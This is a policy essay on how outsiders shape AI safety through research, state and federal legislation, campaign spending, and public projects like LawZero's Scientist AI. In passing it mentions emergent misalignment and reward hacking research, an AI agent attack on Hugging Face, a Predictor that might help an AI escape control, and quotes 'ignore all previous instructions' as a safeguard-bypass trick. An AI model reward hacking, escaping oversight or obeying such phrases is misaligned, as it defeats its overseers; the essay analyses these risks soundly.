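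Outsiders have the models and computing power they need for much other research. Africa and Holmes ran their experiments on open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using only 5,000 training examples for each task. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two advanced chips for each attempt to retrain a model. A university or a small nonprofit can afford experiments of this size. AISI's tests showed that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, at least at hacking.

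Research on emergent misalignment shows how much researchers outside AI companies can do with open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn studied four of these models. Like OpenAI, they found internal features that controlled the misbehavior. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Other researchers can check this result because the documents came from a public collection of training text, whereas OpenAI's data is private.

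Paid access lets outside researchers do more. Betley's group could fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to customers, and they made an important discovery about a leading company's model without having its weights. Researchers can't buy every kind of access, however. Apollo needed special permission to read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI limited how much Apollo could read and for how long.

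Companies don't do all of their own safety research on their best models either. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were cheaper or older than Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic then applied the methods to its later production models. The researchers acknowledged having no systematic evidence about how well the methods would work as models grew. An outsider can do similar early experiments on a good open-weight model, but only a developer can try the resulting methods in a full production run.

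The objection is therefore strongest for dangers that first appear in the most capable models and for testing whether a safeguard still works after large-scale training, but much weaker for finding new problems and inventing methods. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting only on fixed sets of examples. Anthropic then tried it in the reinforcement learning it uses for production models. Later research cited by Africa and Holmes found that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in that kind of training.

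## Advocacy and the laws that non-developers have helped to pass

A law can require every developer to take a precaution, and no company can repeal it on its own. By contrast, no company has to use a better safety method that a researcher publishes. A company that pays for extra tests voluntarily may also fall behind its rivals, but the disadvantage is much smaller if the law requires the same tests from all of them.

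Even Amodei wants such laws, so someone who refuses to build AI might see lawmaking as a more direct route than founding a careful company and hoping others copy it. But developers also help shape the laws, and they have more money and know more about the technology.

### Lobbyists, campaigners and donors

Expert lobbying groups draft bills, brief legislators and negotiate amendments, mostly out of public view. One of the largest in the United States is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which gets money from donors concerned about AI safety. It backs state laws because it expects states to act much faster than Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

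Public campaigners try to change what voters and politicians demand. PauseAI holds protests calling for a halt to development of the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 30,000 signatures in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. ControlAI works more like a lobbying group, but its demands go much further than those of most lobbyists.

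Political donors try to influence who writes the laws. In the United States, they often give to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Lobbyists have the clearest record of changing laws, because bill texts and legislative records show some of what they asked for and got. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

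| Measure | Main duties | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, yearly outside audits, no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
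| Code of Practice (EU) | Assess and reduce severe risks, usually with outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to the RAISE Act, plus a yearly outside audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | None for developers; the state designates verification bodies | Takes effect in January 2027 |
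| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Audits, continuous outside assessment of the largest developers, emergency orders to stop a model | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

### From a veto to the first state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 with three nonprofit sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

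Newsom also asked a panel of experts for advice, and it recommended more modest measures such as public reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, making the new state bill pointless. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general and Republican governors, who probably mattered more to Republican senators. The vote is therefore better evidence that a broad coalition can influence Congress than that AI safety groups can.

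Newsom signed SB 53 that September, after Anthropic endorsed it. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) notes. Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the New York act at first required outside audits but lost this requirement during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

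By the end of 2025, non-developers had helped turn some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties, but they had failed to get the most demanding part of SB 1047 into law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model.

### How Illinois kept its audit

Illinois took up proposals to require outside audits in 2026, after such proposals had failed in California and New York. The history of its bill, SB 315, is unusually well documented.

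In *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, Moore (2026) reports that state senators heard testimony in April on nearly four dozen AI bills. They also held private talks with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a broader bill that would also have made companies plan how to protect children who use chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after the negotiations produced what she called "recommendations and red lines". Moore doesn't say who set the red lines, but Anthropic had supported the broader bill.

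The Illinois bill drew heavily on the California and New York laws. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to copy those laws so that the states would create a single national standard in practice. Copying made the bill easier for companies to accept, but it also meant Illinois started from texts that developers had already helped to soften.

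The audit was the main addition. TechNet, an industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Three other trade groups also opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability, and later attributed that support to an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

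Legislators then amended SB 315 at the request of the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the nonprofit Secure AI. CNHI reports that the amendments delayed the deadline from 2027 to 2028, required companies to publish more, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. The Daily Herald reports that the amendments also spelled out auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets, and that the House passed the bill 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

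The bill probably passed in large part because Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Opponents could hardly argue that the audit was unworkable when companies that would have to undergo it had said they could accept it. Pritzker signed the bill two days before OpenAI's agents began the operation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and no earlier dramatic incident explains the result. Non-developers helped to keep the idea of an audit alive through two defeats, and a nonprofit helped to write the final terms. But nothing in the record suggests that legislators would have passed a bill that Anthropic and OpenAI both opposed.

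### What the Illinois audit can find

From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any failures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

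This means a developer can't refuse to hire an auditor, whereas METR has had to negotiate with developers to do its work. Illinois also requires large developers to let employees report problems internally and anonymously, and to send monthly updates to whoever made the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

But the audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises, so a developer that fears a bad audit has a reason to promise less. The auditor doesn't judge whether a model is safe or whether the safeguards are good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks this is sensible while experts still disagree about how to measure safety, though it warns that nobody can audit a statement such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the change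 and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could legally drop a pledge like its former one to halt development.

The fines are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Public embarrassment may deter a company more than the fines do, which would make the published audit report the most valuable part of the law.

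Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together amount to a national framework because they apply to major developers wherever they are based.

### SB 813 and the independent verification organization

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or their developers against set criteria. A law could give IVOs official standing, give them a right to see evidence, and require developers to use them. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, gives them only official standing.

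The bill began as a much bigger change. Its first version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models as safe and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

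That presumption gave companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it could also have protected a careless company that found a lenient certifier. By January 2026 the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, had removed the presumption and proposed a new state commission to designate the verifiers. The final law dropped the commission and instead requires an existing state agency to set up the designation process by 2028, after consulting working groups on what the standards should be.

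*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers don't have to hire a verifier. Without the legal protection, they also have less reason to hire one voluntarily. Insurers or large customers might one day insist on verification, but SB 813 doesn't require them to. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

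The bill analysis *SB 813* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source, which in California usually means the group that proposed it. McNerney has instead credited Newsom's expert panel (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The panel did recommend outside assessment, but a Senate committee had approved the bill in April 2025, before the panel published its final report, so Fathom has the better claim to the idea. No similar record shows who had the liability protection removed.

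McNerney also cited that week's news about the dangers of AI agents when Newsom signed the bill. The bill had been before the legislature for more than a year by then, so those incidents can't explain its design, though they may have made it harder to veto.

Fathom's idea has had more success than its bill. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot program that can approve up to five verifiers, a study in Virginia, a proposed license in Ohio, and the federal FRONTIER Act. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case, which is a weaker form of the protection that California dropped.

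An official license doesn't guarantee independence. Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified evaluators are few, and that many share professional circles and assumptions with developers' staff. They propose that an outside arbitrator settle disputes about access, and that verifiers be free to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. They also want verifiers to look at everyday harms as well as catastrophes. That would help more people, but it could draw scarce experts away from the dangers that concern safety groups most.

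### A code drafted by independent chairs

Europe gave outsiders a more formal role in drafting the Code of Practice, which explains how companies that offer general-purpose models can meet their broad duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. About a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment on the drafts.

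The chapter on safety and security goes further than any American state law. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to assess each model against that standard, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show the AI Office that it does. This makes the code harder to ignore than an ordinary industry promise. The chairs also had an advantage over ARI and Fathom, because they wrote the text themselves and didn't have to persuade a legislator to introduce it. They could do this only because the EU had already passed a binding law for them to interpret. They can also still lose political support. Transformer's *Will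 AI safety become a mass movement?* reported in late 2025 that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the act.

### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Federal attempts to override state AI laws continued after the Senate vote of July 2025. Later that year, Republicans tried to add an override to a defense bill, as President Trump wanted, but dropped it after members of both parties objected. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update.

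In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal rules (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced its frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The bill is much stronger than the state laws in some respects, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to have a federally licensed IVO working continuously. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, and it would judge the quality of the company's safeguards as well as whether the company had kept its promises.

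If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require the secretary to find again that the danger was imminent. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. This would give an outside evaluator a formal way to start stopping a release.

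However, the verifier's standard is weak. The bill accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a lot of danger. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has also floated a draft bill under which the government would act only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The similarity to the FRONTIER Act suggests that a leading developer can accept the emergency power, though it doesn't show who influenced whom.

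In exchange, states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is meant to displace. Non-developers disagree about whether to accept these terms. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more guarded. The Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without a narrower override.

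On paper, supporters of strict rules would gain more than they gave up. But the power to license the verifiers and decide whether to stop a model would belong to the secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss. State attorneys general could still sue over some violations, which would help if the federal government refused to enforce the law, but they couldn't issue the emergency orders.

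The Hugging Face incident gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin cited it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced another bill on testing models on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. The main ideas of the FRONTIER Act were already in the June draft, so the incident drew attention to an existing text. That is a good reason for advocates to have bills ready before anything goes wrong.

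Despite the attention, the FRONTIER Act has not passed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. If the act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

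### Industry money and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports lighter regulation, had raised more than $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave a combined $50 million themselves or through their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. Brockman was funding opponents of strict regulation in the same year that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit.

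The main group on the other side, Public First Action, had about half as much. Anthropic gave it $20 million and undisclosed donors another $30 million. A frontier developer is therefore one of the largest known funders of electoral work for AI safety. Voters who distrust AI companies may see little difference between the two sides.

They spent most heavily against each other over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Groups that favor AI safety spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either AI company. Since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents, we can learn little from the result about the power of industry money, but it does show that safety groups can't guarantee an ally's election by spending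 more.

Otherwise, few of either network's candidates lost. As of an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Groups like these often support people who are likely to win anyway, so these records don't show how many results the groups changed.

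The November results support the same conclusion. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a tracker of industry money, lists 20 federal candidates who took direct donations from AI companies and executives in races without super PAC spending. Eleven won in November, all in races that forecasters had rated likely or solid for their party. Three lost in November, four had lost their primaries, one didn't run and one race was undecided. In North Carolina's Senate race, the donors gave to both candidates. They seem to have been paying for access to whoever won.

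The money may matter more by deterring legislators than by deciding elections. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write a bill like the RAISE Act, and election results would not show that choice. But Axios thought Bores's defeat was unlikely to scare other candidates away from AI safety, and the Illinois House had passed SB 315 with no votes against a month earlier, when Leading the Future was already spending heavily.

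### Whether demands for a halt help or hurt

Campaigners also disagree among themselves about whether to ask for a halt to the most advanced AI or for smaller reforms such as audits.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, believes that a mass movement would damage the smaller reforms. In Leicht's view, the main assets of AI safety groups are their experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Such a campaign might also replace concern about extinction with more popular causes, such as stopping data centers. Legislators might then pass laws that do little about the worst dangers.

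Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that AI safety groups will never match the industry's money, so they need allies who bring votes. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy argues that Congress will eventually legislate on AI and organized voters will shape the result whether or not safety advocates join them. PauseAI adds that lobbyists who work closely with developers let the industry decide which reforms count as reasonable. The history of SB 315 partly supports this complaint.

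Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making their demands look modest, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. The research group Social Change Lab studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, but Transformer reports that they made insulation a much more prominent issue and that moderate groups then won policy changes.

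The comparison is flawed because Insulate Britain used disruptive tactics to press a mild demand, while PauseAI makes a drastic demand but forbids its members to break the law. The British case may show that a movement can survive unpopular methods, but it doesn't show that calling for a halt to AI development makes it easier to pass an audit requirement.

AI advocacy has already had one test of the fear that radicals will discredit moderates. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Illinois House approved SB 315 unanimously the following month, so the attack evidently didn't make legislators unwilling to support moderate regulation, though a worse attack might.

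There is less evidence that radicals have helped. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. Extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll. Accounts of the Illinois negotiations mention lobbyists, trade groups and state officials, but not protesters. Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' position, but Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack.

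## Public and international projects to develop AI

Some campaigners who want to halt the most advanced AI think it could eventually be worth building for the cures and discoveries it might bring, but not by private companies in a race. A company that pauses to study a danger may lose customers to its rivals, and the public has no vote on how much risk the company takes. Governments could give a project's developers time to be careful and make them accountable to more people than a company's shareholders.

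People who hold this view have proposed very different projects. One is an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous work. Another is a shared research center, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would work alongside private companies. A third is a public or nonprofit body that would build a safer kind of AI, as the Canadian nonprofit LawZero is trying to do.

| | International monopoly (MAGIC) | Shared center ("CERN for AI") | Safer system (LawZero) |
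|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any country that joins the treaty | European countries and trusted partners | None |
| Control | Member states, with no voting rules proposed | Member states, with two expert boards | The nonprofit's own leaders |
| Funding | Member states | The EU, member states and companies | Donors, Canada and Germany |
| Power over other developers | A ban on large training runs | None | None |

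### One project with a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty to create the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Andrea Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI.

The treaty would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Member countries would order cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers, to refuse jobs above that limit. The proposal relies on these companies already tracking the size of the jobs they run. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

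Computation is practical to limit because it requires many physical chips, which are hard to hide. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit to fall over time. They suggested starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. That would already outlaw Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, which took about six times as much computation as the limit allows. A higher limit would permit such models but would also let private companies build more capable ones than Hausenloy and colleagues intended.

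Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build systems that they could prove safe and that matched the abilities of existing models. They would build more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Their first products would be tools for particular scientific problems, such as finding medical treatments, and all members would share the results.

Many countries could join the ban, but only a small group of vetted scientists would see the most advanced research. They would work on computers isolated from the internet and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that putting all the research in one place could slow progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

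*Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC as a way to bring powerful AI under democratic oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a budget for MAGIC, say how members would vote, or discuss whether governments would agree to the ban. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty later.

### A shared center without a monopoly

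European leaders have shown more interest in a shared research center. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's resources for AI research much as CERN does for physics, according to The Next Web (2024).

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from CFG, a Brussels think tank. It proposes an AI center whose first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member countries would keep final control through a board of representatives. One expert board would check that the work kept to the center's mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models.

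CFG estimated that the center would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Most would come from the EU, member countries and large companies, but the center could also raise money by licensing its technology and renting out computers. It would employ its own researchers and fund outside teams. It would use an existing kind of EU partnership to avoid waiting for a new treaty. Its central task would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, but it couldn't stop private companies from training their own models.

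The EU has so far created a much smaller project called RAISE, a network of research institutions without a central laboratory. It started with €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. CFG's *The RAISE trilemma* warned that without a clearer focus, RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once".

### How Scientist AI would work

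Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues had proposed it a few months earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think the main danger comes from agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Developers train models to imitate human writing, which may teach the models human drives such as self-preservation, and then reward them for answers that people like, which may teach them to flatter or deceive.

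The core of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a 5% probability to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. An ordinary language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next word.

Before training, LawZero would sort the data into facts and things people have said. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of computer programs would count as facts. If an author claimed in an article that a drug worked, the data would record only that the author had made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether it was true. The Predictor should then learn to explain human writing instead of imitating it. It would treat the instruction to "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for getting around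 a chatbot's safeguards, only as evidence that somebody had written those words.

Training would reward the Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data, not for what happened after it gave an answer. The danger is that a predictor could make its own predictions come true, which LawZero compares to a soccer player who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer one effect over another.

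For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor would estimate the probability that each statement is true and use the statements to reach its answer. People could read them to check the reasoning.

Separate software would decide whether to release the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The software would use the Predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm with and without an answer. If answering raised the probability from 1% to 30%, the odds of harm would be about 42 times higher, and the software would refuse. LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to check other companies' agents and block harmful actions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

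### The safety argument and its gaps

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To help an AI escape human control, for instance, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate answers. They think very few possible Predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training would favor those few.

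They express the argument as a limit on probability:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one untrained Predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such Predictors up to a thousand times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a thousand.

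The formula follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R. Showing that both are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. To illustrate why R might be tiny, they imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and must make 10,000 wrong judgments to cause a disaster. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^-20,000. But a single blind spot could cause thousands of related errors. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption this figure is little reason to think R is tiny.

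The paper also proposes a test in which researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The argument doesn't cover people who misuse the system, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that someone builds around the Predictor. It also assumes a reliable way to sort the training data, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished method.

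LawZero's results are early. In one experiment described on its research page, open-weight models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and often where. A model might use a similar ability to detect that it was in training, which matters for testing any AI. But the experiment used ordinary language models, so it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work. As of late November 2026, the page did not list a working Scientist AI.

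LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch and a little over US$35 million after a grant from Bill Gates's family fund (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). LawZero plans to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

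### What governments have built by 2026

Apertus is one of the few large language models that public institutions have trained from scratch. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Leading companies keep their training data secret, but researchers can search Apertus's data for the source of unwanted behavior.

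Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10^24 operations, according to the standard estimate based on model size and training data. That is about 6% of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so Apertus doesn't help researchers study dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

The EU wants to get closer to the frontier. In February 2026 it opened a competition to train a frontier model on its public supercomputers (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winning project, EUROPA, plans to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). Even if such a model used all 400 billion parameters for every token, training it on as much text as Apertus would take only about a third of the compute set as the SB 53 threshold.

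Europe's public computing centers for AI, known as AI factories, are also small. The EU would spend at most €400 million on computers for one factory, which CFG calculated in early 2025 could buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips. At the time, OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The EU has since planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but companies will keep expanding too.

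The US government's Genesis Mission uses AI and the national laboratories' computers for scientific research. The Department of Energy said the mission had grown to nearly 300 projects within a year, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. A national program also gives academic researchers access to computers and models, and California is planning CalCompute. These programs help researchers use AI, but none is meant to replace private frontier developers.

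The table shows roughly how long each public budget would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at its third-quarter 2026 rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter.

| Budget | How long it would last Anthropic |
|---|---|
| RAISE's initial funding, €107 million | 1 day |
| Canada and Germany's grant to LawZero, up to C$300 million | 2 days |
| Computers for one EU AI factory, up to €400 million | 4 days |
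| Proposed "CERN for AI", €30 billion to €35 billion | 1 year |

LawZero may not need a frontier company's budget to test its ideas, but it may need one to build a Predictor that guards against the most capable agents, because the Predictor would have to understand plans that those agents might try to disguise. CFG cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers with less money can still make important advances. But the €30 billion plan that CFG considers necessary would provide only about a third as much per year as Anthropic now spends on compute.

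### Lessons from CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN shows that countries can share control of a scientific project for decades. European governments founded it in 1954, and each member state has one vote on its governing council. Its annual budget is about $1.2 billion, according to the advocacy page *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*. But its large projects are slow. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started running in 2008. CERN expects a decision around 2028 on its next collider, which would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

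ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a joint project of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but in 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research to 2034. Each member supplies parts, which gives its industry some of the work but makes the project harder to coordinate. The estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

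Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, was much faster. Countries signed its founding agreement in August 1964, and its first satellite reached orbit the following April. The American company Comsat managed the system and began with about 61% of the votes, because votes depended on investment. The United States already had the technology and was willing to share it on those terms. Members later reduced the American share, and governments privatized the organization in 2001.

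An AI consortium could copy Intelsat by starting with the models, chips and staff of American companies. It might be running within a year, but other member countries would have little power at first. If they insisted on equal votes and a share of the work for their own industries, they would risk delays like ITER's.

### Whether public control would make AI safer

Critics fear that government projects would turn a race between companies into a race between countries. Some European projects already present themselves in these terms. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is giving up to ten teams as much as €25 million each, and will help up to three of them raise up to €1 billion to found frontier laboratories. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* calls for Europe to be a "counterweight" to the United States and China. Canada's AI minister praised even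 LawZero's funding for adding to the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

Supporters of MAGIC reply that a joint project would give countries less reason to race, because members would share the benefits and trust that nobody else was building a more powerful system in secret. The fusion experiment ITER shows that rivals can work together for many years, but AI that can break into computers offers a much larger immediate military advantage than ITER does.

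The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. The United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused the controls while the United States still had the bombs, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The country leading in AI would face a similar problem under MAGIC, because it would have to give up its lead before it could be sure its rivals had stopped.

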